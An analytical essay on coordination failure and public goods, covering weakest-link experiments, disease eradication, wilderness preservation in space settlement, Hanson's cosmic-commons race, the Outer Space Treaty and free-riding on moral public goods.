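In the smallpox campaign, governments had months or years to talk to each other. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested what people do in a weakest-link game when they can't talk. Devetag and Ortmann, in *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments, describe the design. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a whole number from 1 to 7, with higher numbers standing for more effort. In dollars, each player earned

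0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest number anyone chose) − 0.10 × (the player's own number).

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Once everyone had settled on the same number, no player could gain by switching alone, but everyone earned the most at 7.

The groups quickly slid to 1 and stayed there through the tenth round. In four of the six sessions, the experimenters then removed the cost of choosing a high number, and the players soon chose 7. When the cost returned, they went back to 1, although they had just seen everyone succeed. Other researchers found the same decline in groups of 6 to 14.

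In a large group, a small doubt about each of the other players is enough to make caution the better choice, so the players weren't necessarily being selfish or foolish. Suppose for simplicity that everyone chooses either 7 or 1. A 7 earns $1.30 if all the others choose 7 and $0.10 if they don't, whereas a 1 always earns $0.70. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all the others choose it is at least one half. In a pair, that means being 50% confident in one person. In a group of 15, a player needs about 95% confidence in each of the other 14, because 0.95 to the 14th power is about 0.49.

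Pairs did much better. Two people who played together repeatedly reached the best result, though people whose partners changed at random did not. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, also found less free-riding with weakest-link goods than with summed or best-shot goods, as Hirshleifer had predicted. So Hirshleifer's optimism fits very small groups better than large ones.

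Later experiments restored coordination in many ways. Devetag and Ortmann's list includes smaller groups, more rounds, a lower cost of effort, a larger reward for the best result and letting players see what others chose. Letting players announce their intentions also helps, even when the announcements are free and non-binding. In one experiment, a small group learned to cooperate, then admitted new members who knew its history, and kept cooperating as it grew.

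Charging people to take part also works. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993), in *Asset Markets as an Equilibrium Selection Mechanism*, sold the right to play, and players could infer something from the price about what the others were likely to do. If someone pays $1 for a place in a game where playing cautiously earns $0.70, they presumably expect the group to do better.

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. I find this persuasive for teams and firms, which can talk, keep records and choose their members, but less reassuring for worldwide goals. They admit that researchers have given little attention to how well these results carry over to real life. An auction also leaves out anyone who won't pay for a place, while a worldwide prohibition has to cover those people too.

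### When one group wants something else

All the players in these experiments would have preferred that everyone choose 7, but they failed to coordinate because they doubted each other. A group that likes factory farming would refuse to end it even if it trusted everyone else to do so, and better communication may only make that refusal clearer.

Changing one number in the dike game shows the difference. Suppose one of the two islanders lives on a boat and gets no benefit from staying dry. Building would only lower his payoff by 1, so he won't build, whatever his neighbour does. The neighbour knows this and won't build along the coast either. Promises can't help, because the boat owner would have no reason to keep his.

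Barrett distinguishes several situations that a disease campaign might face. Eradication may cost the world more than it is worth, so countries should settle for control. Or it may be so valuable that every country would eliminate the disease even if no other country did. In a *coordination game*, each country wants to eliminate the disease if all the others do, so it needs only assurance that they will. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, the world would gain from eradication, but the last country would not gain enough to eliminate the disease. In that case, Barrett argues, eradication needs an outside enforcer, and WHO has no power to punish a country that refuses. Barrett concludes in *Global Disease Eradication* that eradication will in general require strong international institutions.

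The last countries to eliminate smallpox were trying to, so its eradication did not test whether one dissenting group can defeat a worldwide goal. India had failed on its own because it lacked technical and managerial expertise, and Ethiopia and Somalia had wars, refugees and few roads. Money, vaccine and trained staff could solve those problems, and WHO officials could often win over reluctant governments by going directly to their leaders. No government wanted its people to have smallpox. Eradication is therefore strong evidence that the world can overcome weakness and inertia in its least prepared places, but we can learn little from it about a place whose rulers want to keep what everyone else wants to end.

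A worldwide prohibition can run into both problems at once, and outsiders may find them hard to tell apart. A government may keep its factory farms because it fears its farmers will lose out to foreign competitors, or because its people want cheap meat. In the first case, a treaty that binds those competitors could change its mind. In the second, the abolitionists have to persuade, pay or force people to stop.

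### The number of groups

Even if dissent is rare, at least one group is likely to dissent once there are enough groups. If each of n groups complies with probability p, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them comply is pⁿ. The table shows this chance when p is 0.99, and the value of p needed for a 50% chance that all of them comply.

| Number of groups | Chance that all comply if each does with probability 99% | Reliability needed for an even chance |
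|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.93% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 99.99993% |

Having many groups makes a strict goal almost certain to fail, but it makes a goal that tolerates a little dissent safer. If a campaign succeeds when no more than 2% of groups refuse, its chance of success is 92% with 100 groups and more than 99% with 1,000. This is because the fraction that refuses settles close to 1% as the number of groups grows.

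Independence is a strong assumption, because groups share histories, religions, laws and trading partners. Suppose 1,000 groups have all inherited the same tradition against factory farming, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, each group independently complies with probability 0.9999, and if it is weak, with probability 0.9801. Each group's overall probability of complying is still 0.99, but the chance that all of them comply is about 45%, compared with 0.004% if the groups were fully independent. An abolitionist should therefore care a great deal about what groups have in common, not only how reliable each one is.

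A prohibition is also more likely to fail the longer it must last. Smallpox had no known animal host, so countries could stop vaccinating once the last chain of infection between people ended. A ban on factory farming would have to be maintained indefinitely, because someone could build a new farm at any time. If each of 100 groups independently has a 1% chance of abandoning the prohibition in any century, the chance that they all keep it for ten centuries is about 0.004%, the same as the chance that 1,000 such groups all comply for one century.

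Settlement across space would probably raise n, and it would weaken what groups have in common. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so settlers on opposite sides could not consult each other and would learn of a breach only long afterwards. If each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach made one independent decision, the probability of dissent in each would have to be about one in 29 billion for there to be an even chance that all complied. Real settlers might divide into many groups within each galaxy.

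But the number of groups doesn't have to grow with distance. All the settlers might descend from a few founding groups and carry the same rules with them, or one authority might govern them all. The experiment with growing groups offers some hope that newcomers can keep up a good practice, but those newcomers knew the record of the people they joined, and their earnings depended on those people's choices. A settler 50,000 light years from the nearest abolitionist would have much less reason to follow the rules.

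## Can anyone keep part of the universe untouched while others expand?

Some people want certain places, such as a rainforest, the deep sea or the rings of Saturn, to stay as they are, even if they never intend to visit. Economists use the term *existence value* for the value a person places on a thing's existence, apart from any use of it. For people who hold such values, here called preservationists, even a peaceful and prosperous settlement there can be a loss.

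The idea entered economics through John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future. In the 1950s he compared rival plans to dam Hells Canyon, on the Snake River, by the electricity, flood control and navigation they offered, and treated the wild canyon's beauty as outside economics. He changed his mind in "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), arguing that if people feel poorer when a canyon disappears under a reservoir, the canyon was part of their real income, and the dam makes them worse off even if they had no plans to visit.

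Krutilla gave two reasons to lean towards preservation. A country that leaves a canyon alone can still build a dam there later, but it can't get the canyon back after building the dam. New technology also keeps providing substitutes for raw materials, whereas nobody can manufacture a substitute for a unique landscape, so the canyon should become more valuable over time compared with the dam. Both reasons seem to apply to other planets.

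Existence value is harder to measure because nobody buys or sells the existence of a species, but by the 1980s economists were using it to estimate the benefits of government projects and the damages that polluting companies should pay. *How Much Is God Worth?*, a critical account from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, traces this history. Its title suggests one worry, that people value the existence of all sorts of things, so an economist who prices a distant wilderness has no obvious place to stop. In 1993 a panel of leading economists convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration accepted existence value but urged great care to prevent its misuse.

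The answer also depends on whether economists ask how much people would pay to secure a wild area or how much they would need to receive to feel no worse off after losing it. *The Sale of Solitude*, in the magazine *Resources*, points out that the second sum is likely to be larger when the area makes up much of someone's real income. Suppose a shepherd has $10,000 a year and, at any income, values having a wild valley as much as a tenfold rise in income. She would pay at most $9,000 a year to save the valley, but would need an extra $90,000 a year to make up for its loss. The first figure matters if the law lets anyone build there, and the second matters if the law protects the valley. In space, the starting point may be that a place belongs to whoever reaches it.

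### Claiming a place in order to leave it alone

If preservationists stay at home, somebody else may settle the distant galaxy they want left alone. To keep it wild, they have to arrive before the settlers and be able to turn them away. That takes ships, fuel and bases, and probably mines and factories to build more ships. The gardeners can accept this because they want land in order to use it, but the preservationists have to use up some of what they want to protect.

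How much people spoil a galaxy by guarding it depends on what they count as untouched. They might guard it almost without changing it if a small probe in orbit does no harm, but they can't guard it at all if any human trace ruins it.

Preservationists' prospects also depend on whether they want some wilderness or want everything left alone. Suppose one developed star system can guard 99 wild ones. Preservationists with a quarter of all systems could then keep 24.75% of all systems wild, so a share serves them nearly as well as it serves the gardeners. But if they want no place anywhere to change, their guaranteed value is zero, like the abolitionists'. In one way they are worse off, because abolitionists can expand without opening any farms, while preservationists can't expand without changing the places they settle. Their losses are also permanent, because a farm can be closed but a mined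 planet can't be made untouched again.

For preservationists, gathering flexible influence first and using it later works only if the gathering leaves something to preserve.

### Wildfire

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what kind of settlers would lead a long expansion through space. Robin Hanson, an economist, treats stars as oases in a desert. A colony lands at an oasis, grows, and launches "seeds" towards other oases. He assumes that the first seed to land keeps the oasis, because it's hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty one against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His argument then runs as follows:

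1. Colonies want different things, and each decides how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, and how fast and sturdy to make them.
2. The colonies whose choices carry their descendants outwards fastest reach the next empty oases first.
3. After enough generations, the settlers at the front all descend from colonies that did whatever it took to stay there, whatever the founders valued.
4. If the colonies at the front could still multiply, some could give up part of that growth for more speed and pull ahead. At a stable front, therefore, only one of all the seeds launched from an oasis survives, on average, to found a new colony.

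So all growth at the oases goes into replacing seeds that die on the way. Settlers would devote a great deal of their resources to making seeds sturdier. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the journey, halving the rate at which dust and radiation destroy seeds raises the odds to one in a million, and halving it again raises them to one in a thousand.

A preservationist colony that refused to strip its oasis of resources would launch fewer seeds and fall behind. It might survive where it was, but other colonies' descendants would decide what happened at the frontier.

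Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly standing. Settlers rushing to expand would skip resources that support only slow growth, and they would miss some resource-rich places. He suggests that an alien expansion could have passed by our own Solar System, which would explain why we see so much unused starlight and matter.

So even an unrestrained race may leave some wilderness. But nobody would have chosen it, and the places that support fast growth would be settled first. It might not last either, because a slower wave of settlers could follow and use what the first one left. Hanson notes that a second wave from the same origin, moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, would have covered less than half of the volume the first wave had. The region nearest the origin would still be exposed, since the second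 wave reaches it soonest.

Hanson's model predicts this outcome only if settlers have varied or changeable values, colonies are free to act on them, and selection has enough time to work. He leaves property rights and other forms of coordination between colonies to later research. Hanson (2008) later contrasts descendants who would plunder their surroundings as fast as possible with others who would disturb them as little as possible. He argues that which kind prevails depends on how strongly people coordinate during a crucial era.

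### How much would a race burn?

Wei Dai takes Hanson's model as a reason to doubt that space settlement has the fixed total Taylor's theorem needs. He illustrates this with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Player A spends an amount c_A of its own holding on the contest, player B spends c_B, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they spent. Player A ends up with

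(0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B).

If neither spent anything and they agreed to split the second galaxy, each would end up with 1. But if B spends nothing, A can take the whole second galaxy with a tiny effort, so restraint isn't stable without an agreement. A does best to raise its spending until the last unit spent wins exactly one unit back, which happens when c_B/(c_A + c_B)² = 1. By symmetry both spend the same amount c, so c/(4c²) = 1 and c = 0.25. Each spends half of its original holding, wins half of the second galaxy, and ends up with 0.75.

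More competitors make things worse. If ten groups each own a tenth of the first galaxy, then by the same calculation each spends 0.09 of a galaxy from its 0.1. They split the second galaxy evenly and end up with 0.11 each, when they could have had 0.2.

A larger prize can reduce the share of resources lost, because players can't spend more than they own. When two players compete for two galaxies, each spends everything it has, and together they lose a third of the total. If the prize is 99 galaxies, they still spend everything, but the loss is only 1% of the total. So in a single contest, the waste is large only if the prize is similar in size to what the players already own. A long expansion might involve many such contests, with each newly settled region becoming the budget for the next.

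If player A is a preservationist, burning means consuming wild land. A keeps 0.75 of a galaxy wild by competing and 0.5 by staying at home. A preservationist who wants as much wilderness as possible should therefore compete, but one who wants to save the particular places in the first galaxy might rather lose the second.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the contest resembles real space settlement. As he understands the physics, a group could use a very small fraction of its resources to send out an enormous number of probes at close to the highest possible speed, so using more would gain it almost nothing. He says he hasn't looked into this seriously and could be wrong.

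A rough calculation shows why his view is plausible. The table gives the energy of a moving probe, as a multiple of the energy in its mass, and how far it falls behind a beam of light over a million light years.

| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Energy of motion | Arrives after the light by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6 times its mass | 10,100 years |
| 0.999 | 21 times its mass | 1,000 years |
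| 0.9999 | 70 times its mass | 100 years |

Each additional nine in a probe's speed, such as going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed, takes more than three times as much energy as the one before and saves a tenth as much time. Reaching many places also seems to take few resources. Even if each one-tonne probe required turning a thousand tonnes of matter into energy, sending one to each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would use about one part in 100 trillion of the Sun's mass. The real total could be much higher, since the probes also have to slow down and survive the trip. But *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts a similar argument by the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, where it could copy itself and send probes to every star.

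Dai first replied that the energy needed to go faster rises steeply near the speed of light. Another participant answered that once ships are close enough to that speed, going faster gives no meaningful advantage. Dai granted this, but argued that a group could still gain by sending more ships, including warships and escorts. He also questioned whether settlers can launch directly across the universe. If they have to travel in stages, and can quickly turn a star's mass into energy, he argued, colonies along the way will keep finding new targets at the edge of their range and will want to burn their resources to get there first.

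Hanson's model also depends on the number and length of the hops. According to *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Hanson assumes short distances and therefore many generations, which gives selection time to work. Long-range settlement of the kind Armstrong and Sandberg describe takes few generations and limited resources. But their plan isn't designed for speed, so competition among the settlers could lead to different strategies.

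Another participant, who had spent some time on the question, once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of a galaxy, but now puts the chance at around 30%. He noted that Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction of resources would be lost, and are consistent with a loss of less than a millionth. He thinks there are no strong arguments either way yet. That seems right, though the arithmetic supports Greenblatt on speed and doesn't settle Dai's point about the number of ships. If the race used few resources, preservationists could reach distant galaxies early, but so could everyone else.

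Greenblatt also thinks that groups could negotiate their way out of a wasteful race fairly easily. Dai replied that this doesn't restore strategy-stealing, because the side more willing to risk ruin gets the better deal. His example has two players, of whom at most one can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first. It can press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players, surrender, or pass the button to B, who then has the same choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

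B would press, because it expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and only 1.5 from passing. So A expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if it passes, 1.8 if it presses and 2 if it surrenders. A therefore surrenders. Nothing burns, but B gets everything. Preservationists may well be in A's position if they would rather see a rival settle a galaxy than have a war wreck it.

### Rivals who like waste

In Dai's contest, both players regret what they burn, and both would gain by agreeing to stop. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about rivals with *locust-like* values, who prize growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. He compares them with an AI that wants paperclips. That AI would burn a galaxy only if doing so got it more paperclips in the end, so it would gladly join an agreement not to waste galaxies. A locust-like rival might burn a galaxy just to reach the next one 1% faster, and it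 would not want such an agreement.

Dai's example shows how this breaks strategy-stealing. A locust that doesn't mind burning its half of the first galaxy will spend all 0.5 of it. If the other player copies this, it gets half of the second galaxy and keeps nothing of the first, for a total of 0.5. Its best reply is to spend only about 0.21, which leaves it with 0.29 of the first galaxy and 0.29 of the second, or 0.59 in total before rounding each share. The locust takes the other 0.71 of the second galaxy. So the player with something to protect must either give up more of what it values to match the locust's spending or lose influence.

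The effect of a small speed advantage depends on where the groups are heading. Locusts that expand 1% faster in their own direction cover only about 3% more volume than a slower group in the same time. But if both groups head for the same galaxies and the first to arrive keeps them, the locusts could get all of them.

Carlsmith doesn't claim to know whether wasteful burning really increases speed, since he says the physics is outside his expertise. It is also unclear whether anyone will have locust-like values. Greenblatt thinks strongly locust-like values are unlikely among the groups that will negotiate, but Carlsmith sees a gradual pressure towards them, because groups that come to value power and growth for their own sake may outcompete those that value them only as a means. Hanson's model describes one way this could happen, but it requires many generations, and there might be too few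 if settlement happens in a few long hops.

Much also depends on whether attack or defence is easier in space. Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that defence has the advantage, and their certainty surprises him. Preservationists with a quarter of all resources might face rivals who put the other three-quarters into an attack. If each unit of resources spent on defence stops 100 units of attack, the preservationists need to spend 3% of what they hold. If it stops ten, they need to spend 30%, and if it stops three, they need to spend everything, which leaves no wilderness. An agreement to limit weapons would help against rivals who find arms a burden, but locusts would be glad to build more.

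As a remedy, Carlsmith considers preventing such values from arising or gaining much power. That could require enforced limits on settlement, growth or weapons, which he finds frightening in their own right. He also warns against assuming that a locust world would be empty, since beings able to build spaceships might be conscious and even cooperate. But a preservationist would find little comfort in that, because those beings would have used the land.

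### One-eighth of the Solar System

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan propose that people develop no more than one-eighth of the Solar System and leave the rest as wilderness, meaning only that it would be off limits to development. They argue that this rule is less restrictive than it sounds, because one-eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's iron ore reserves.

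Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth as the limit because steady growth would use up the rest quickly. At 3.5% a year, use doubles about every 20 years, so an economy that has used an eighth of its resources will have used a quarter after one doubling, half after two and everything after three. They estimate that people would reach the one-eighth point in about 400 years and run out of resources 60 years later. The limit would serve as a warning, leaving people those 60 years to adapt to an economy that no longer uses more every year.

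Larger reserves would not delay this for long. Adding the Kuiper Belt and the Oort cloud, the icy bodies beyond Neptune, would allow only a few more doublings. At 3.5% annual growth, ten times the resources would last 67 years longer. Even if each of the roughly 10²² stars within reach had as many resources as the solar system, growth at that rate would require all of them within another 1,500 years, long before anyone could reach more than a tiny fraction of those stars. Such growth must therefore end early in any expansion, whatever people decide about wilderness.

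The rule suits people who want plenty of wilderness, but someone who wants the whole Solar System left alone would reject it. It also limits everyone's combined use, so a country can't satisfy it just by keeping its own use under an eighth, because eight countries that each took an eighth would leave nothing.

A single country that refused to stop would do little harm at first. If it held a tenth of the developed eighth and kept growing at 3.5% while everyone else stopped growing, it would take about 125 years to use up the remaining seven-eighths. The proposal depends on people holding back together, as does the biologist E. O. Wilson's plan to reserve half of the Earth's surface for nature. Alan Johnson compares the two in *Half-Earth, the 1/8 Principle, & Ethics of Collective Restraint* (2020).

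Elvis and Milligan would let the fraction vary between worlds. In an example from Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, a large Martian population needs more than an eighth of the planet, so people might protect more of the asteroid belt in exchange. Some places, such as the canyon Valles Marineris, might always stay off limits. Milligan calls the rule "a conversation shaper, an invitation to dialogue", and nobody has the authority to enforce it.

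### What the Outer Space Treaty protects

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, included in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, already restricts claims to the rest of the universe. Article II bars countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Article VI makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to supervise them, so governments can't avoid the treaty by leaving the work to companies.

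The Outer Space Treaty's ban on owning the Moon gives preservationists only limited help, because countries may still use it. Article I leaves all countries free to explore and use celestial bodies and guarantees them free access to every area. The treaty has no rule about who owns mined ore and no limit on how much anyone may mine.

The same provisions also limit anyone who wants to protect a place. A country that wanted to keep a lunar valley untouched could not claim it or close it to others. It could not guard the valley with a military base either, since Article IV forbids bases and fortifications on celestial bodies. It could stay away and ask others to do the same.

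Article IX offers some protection. Countries must avoid the "harmful contamination" of celestial bodies, though the treaty doesn't define the phrase. They must also consult other countries before any activity that might harmfully interfere with those countries' peaceful exploration and use of space. A scientist studying a crater could benefit from this rule. Someone who values the crater's existence and wants nobody to use it would have a weaker case, because they would have no activity there for others to interfere with.

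Countries could amend the treaty to add nature reserves, but under Article XV an amendment binds only those that accept it. Any country can also leave the treaty with one year's notice. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than 40 years to reach the nearest star, so a government could launch one while bound by the treaty and withdraw long before it arrived.

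## Why might groups that share a goal fail to pay for it?

A goal can fail even when nobody opposes it, because each person who shares it would rather someone else paid. Preservationists and abolitionists, by contrast, lose when somebody else wants to use what they want left alone.

The economist Milton Friedman described the problem in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), in a passage on private charity that Forethought quotes. The sight of poverty distressed him and its relief pleased him, but he wrote that "I am benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation". People might therefore all be willing to give if everyone else did, but unwilling without that assurance. Friedman thought public pressure could provide the assurance in a small community, but that this was much harder in a large, impersonal one.

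Forethought credits later economists with developing the idea, among them Hochman and Rodgers in "Pareto Optimal Redistribution" (1969). A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Taking money from the rich to help the poor can be a Pareto improvement if the rich care enough about the poor.

Christiano (2020) named such cases in *Moral public goods*. A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, and that benefits them all no matter who pays for it. In his example, a kingdom has a million peasants and a thousand nobles, and each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Welfare grows with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar raises a peasant's welfare 10,000 times as much as a noble's. Each noble cares as much about all the peasants together as about herself, so she cares a million times less about any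 one peasant than about herself.

A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but the noble cares a millionth as much about the peasant's welfare as about her own. Giving the dollar away is worth one cent to her, so she keeps it. If a tax takes a dollar from each of the 1,000 nobles and gives the money to the peasants, that is worth $10 to her and costs her $1, so she votes for the tax.

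The tax becomes less attractive to her as the peasants get richer. Her favourite rate is 45%, which leaves the nobles with the same total income as the peasants. By her values, this is as good as tripling her own income while the peasants stay poor. Christiano says the nobles would prefer even a 90% tax to none. That is about the highest rate she would accept, because it would cut her income from 10,000 to 1,000 and raise each peasant's from 1 to 10, which she values exactly as much as no tax. Christiano thinks the argument supports rates of around 50%.

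He was arguing against the libertarian David Friedman, who claims that donations can feed the hungry as well as taxes can.

A reader of *Moral public goods* doubted that real donors resemble the nobles. He argued that donors who wanted a world without extreme poverty would try harder to get everyone to contribute, so perhaps they mostly want to look like good people. He later conceded that he had overlooked the World Bank and the international target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. Few countries meet the target, which could be because they mostly want to look good, or because they are willing to pay but can't hold one another to a promise.

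### A hundred trillion dollars

Forethought applies the idea to people deciding what to do with enormous wealth. There are 10 billion of them, with $100 trillion in total, and they can buy three things at a dollar a unit. *Basics* are food, shelter and luxuries, which soon lose their appeal. *Self-sims* are simulations of oneself, which nobody else values. *Consensium* stands for whatever everyone values a little, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Person i's wellbeing is

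uᵢ = √xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where xᵢ is the person's spending on basics, yᵢ is their spending on self-sims, and g is everybody's spending on consensium added together. Consensium is a public good because g includes every dollar, whoever spent it.

Suppose one person owns everything. After the owner has spent $x on basics, another dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x) to their wellbeing. That amount falls to 0.025 when x reaches $400, and beyond that point a dollar of self-sims adds more. A dollar of consensium adds only five trillionths, so the owner never buys any.

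If the 10 billion people have $10,000 each and decide separately, each makes the same comparison and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims.

Suppose they agree that everyone will spend the same amount on consensium. For each dollar a person spends on it, the group then spends 10 billion dollars in total, which adds 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person's wellbeing. That is twice what a dollar of self-sims adds, and more than a dollar of basics adds once a person has spent $100 on basics. So everyone spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium.

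| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, by agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person values a dollar of self-sims at 0.025, five billion times as much as a dollar of consensium. An agreement among n people makes a member's dollar of consensium worth n × 5 × 10⁻¹², which is more than a dollar of self-sims only when n is above five billion. In general, an agreement needs more members than this ratio to be worth joining. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. With a million people and a ratio of a thousand, everyone gets a thousand times as much value from the agreement as from acting alone.

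The formula also shows why the agreement is hard to keep. Each person's wellbeing is 260 without it and 505 with it. Someone who lets the others pay and spends her own $10,000 on basics and self-sims has a wellbeing of 755. Someone who pays $9,900 while nobody else does gets 10. So each person does better by not paying, whatever the others do. Economists call this *free-riding*.

A partial agreement benefits the people who stay out more than the people who join. Suppose six billion people join and each contributes about $9,722, the equal contribution that is best for them as a group. Members get 308 and the other four billion get 552, so outsiders gain about six times as much from the agreement as members do.

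### Gifts that cancel out

In Forethought's example nobody gives without an agreement, but many real people do. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) studied what such donors do when each treats the others' gifts as fixed. They proved that small transfers of wealth among donors don't change the total amount of the public good.

Ley (1996) states in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* that redistributing income among donors leaves everyone's private spending unchanged if nobody loses more income than they were originally giving. Each donor changes their gift by exactly the amount they gained or lost. This theorem assumes that people want more of both the public good and private goods as they get richer.

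Suppose Ann has $100, Bob has $80, and each wants to maximise their private spending multiplied by the total the two give to a public good. Given the other's gift, each does best when their private spending equals that total. Ann therefore gives $40 and Bob gives $20, for a total of $60, and each has $60 left to spend. If Bob then loses $15 to Ann, she gives $55 and he gives $5. The total is still $60, and each still has $60 to spend.

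In the proof in Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a donor in effect divides a pool made of her own income and everyone else's gifts. If Bob's income falls by $15 and Ann's gift rises by $15, his pool stays the same size, so he divides it the same way.

A group that wins resources from an ally who shares its goal and helps pay for it may gain nothing. Ann took $15 from Bob and is no better off, because he stopped paying for something they both wanted. When donors have the same tastes, they all end up with the same private spending, however unequal their incomes. Ann started with $20 more than Bob but spends no more on herself than he does.

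Larger transfers do have an effect. If Bob loses $30 instead of $15, he stops giving, and Ann, who now has $130, gives $65. The public good grows because wealth has become less equal. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Guest editor's introduction*, list among the surprises of the 1986 paper that evening out incomes can reduce the amount people give.

Non-donors can even gain by giving money to a donor. In an example that Faias and colleagues take from Cornes and Sandler, only one of three people gives to a public good, and the other two hand him a dollar each. If he spends enough of the $2 on the good, the increase is worth more than a dollar to each of the other two, and all three are better off.

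Donors acting separately also give too little. Ann and Bob would both prefer to spend $45 each on themselves and $90 on the public good. The shortfall grows as more people share the same total wealth. With these tastes, n people with equal incomes spend 1/(n + 1) of their combined wealth on the good, although they would all like to spend half. Ten people spend about 9% and a thousand about 0.1%. Faias and colleagues cite Andreoni's result that in a large population, only the richest give at all.

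The theorem doesn't always hold outside its assumptions. Barbieri and Malueg show that when people don't know how much others value the good, a dollar of outside funding can displace more or less than a dollar of gifts. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* finds that the result fails when donors, such as large countries, take into account how their giving changes prices. In *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, Cornes and Itaya (2004) find that donors acting separately typically produce the wrong mix of public goods as well as too little. Donors may also enjoy giving itself, in which case they won't cut their gifts by a full dollar when somebody else gives a dollar more.

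### Leaving the bill to the largest group

Lukas Finnveden commented on Christiano's list of failures that small groups can gain influence by leaving public goods to large ones. This follows from the same model. Suppose one group holds 90 units of resources, another holds 10, and both have the same tastes as Ann and Bob. The large group spends 45 on defence against asteroids and keeps 45. The small group would have been content with 27.5 units of defence, so it gives nothing and keeps its 10.

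The small group began with 10% of all resources and now has 18% of what remains. If everyone's holdings then grow at the same rate and the groups keep facing the same choice, the small group's share rises to 31%, then 47%, then half. The large group loses its lead because it is the only one with enough at stake to spend resources on the shared goal, even though the small group is no better at gathering them.

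Copying the small group's strategy doesn't help the large group. If the large group split into nine groups of 10, as in Jessica Taylor's theorem, all of them would refuse to pay. They would keep 90% of the resources, and nobody would stop the asteroid. The theorem assumes a fixed total, but here the total depends on somebody paying.

The large group could threaten to stop paying unless the small one contributes. But the small group has little reason to believe the threat, since the large group would lose more than anybody if the world went undefended. The large group might instead tax the small one or refuse to trade with it. The small group's advantage therefore depends on how much the large group would lose by punishing it.

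### Taxes and norms

Governments are the usual answer to free-riding, and Forethought thinks they are the best one available. But a small tax achieves nothing if donors are already giving. Warr (1982) showed that donors cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar the government takes from them and spends on the public good, until they have no gifts left to cut. If Ann would give $40 and Bob $20, and the government taxes them $10 each, they give $30 and $10 instead, and the total stays at $60. Taxing Ann $55 and Bob $35 works because each tax is more than that person would have given, and it raises the $90 they both wanted.

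A government can also change the cost of giving. Faias and colleagues report that two donors can both gain by subsidising each other's gifts, because a gift that attracts matching money buys more.

Where nobody gives voluntarily, as in Forethought's example, a tax displaces no gifts, so every dollar it raises adds to total funding. But people will vote for the tax only if it covers enough of them. In a country of 1.4 billion, a dollar of tax would add 0.007 to each taxpayer's wellbeing, far less than the 0.025 they would get from spending it on self-sims, so they would vote against it. Christiano makes a similar point about foreign aid. If people in rich countries cared equally about themselves, their country and the world, each country acting alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, although everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%. Taxing everyone would require a world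 government, which has its own dangers.

Forethought's other reservation is that even a democracy taxes minorities for goods they don't care about and doesn't fund the goods they do care about. Forethought would prefer power to be spread widely, with governments that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for.

Norms are a less coercive alternative to taxes. People contribute so that others will praise them or won't shun them, or because they think of themselves as cooperative. Forethought doubts that this works in communities larger than a few hundred or a few thousand people. Norms are also hard to renegotiate, and may end up promoting something other than the shared good. How much the size limit matters depends on how many people an agreement needs. A pact among just over a hundred of Christiano's nobles would already be worth joining, and they probably all know one another. Social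 pressure could work in a group like that, but it can't make five billion strangers pay.

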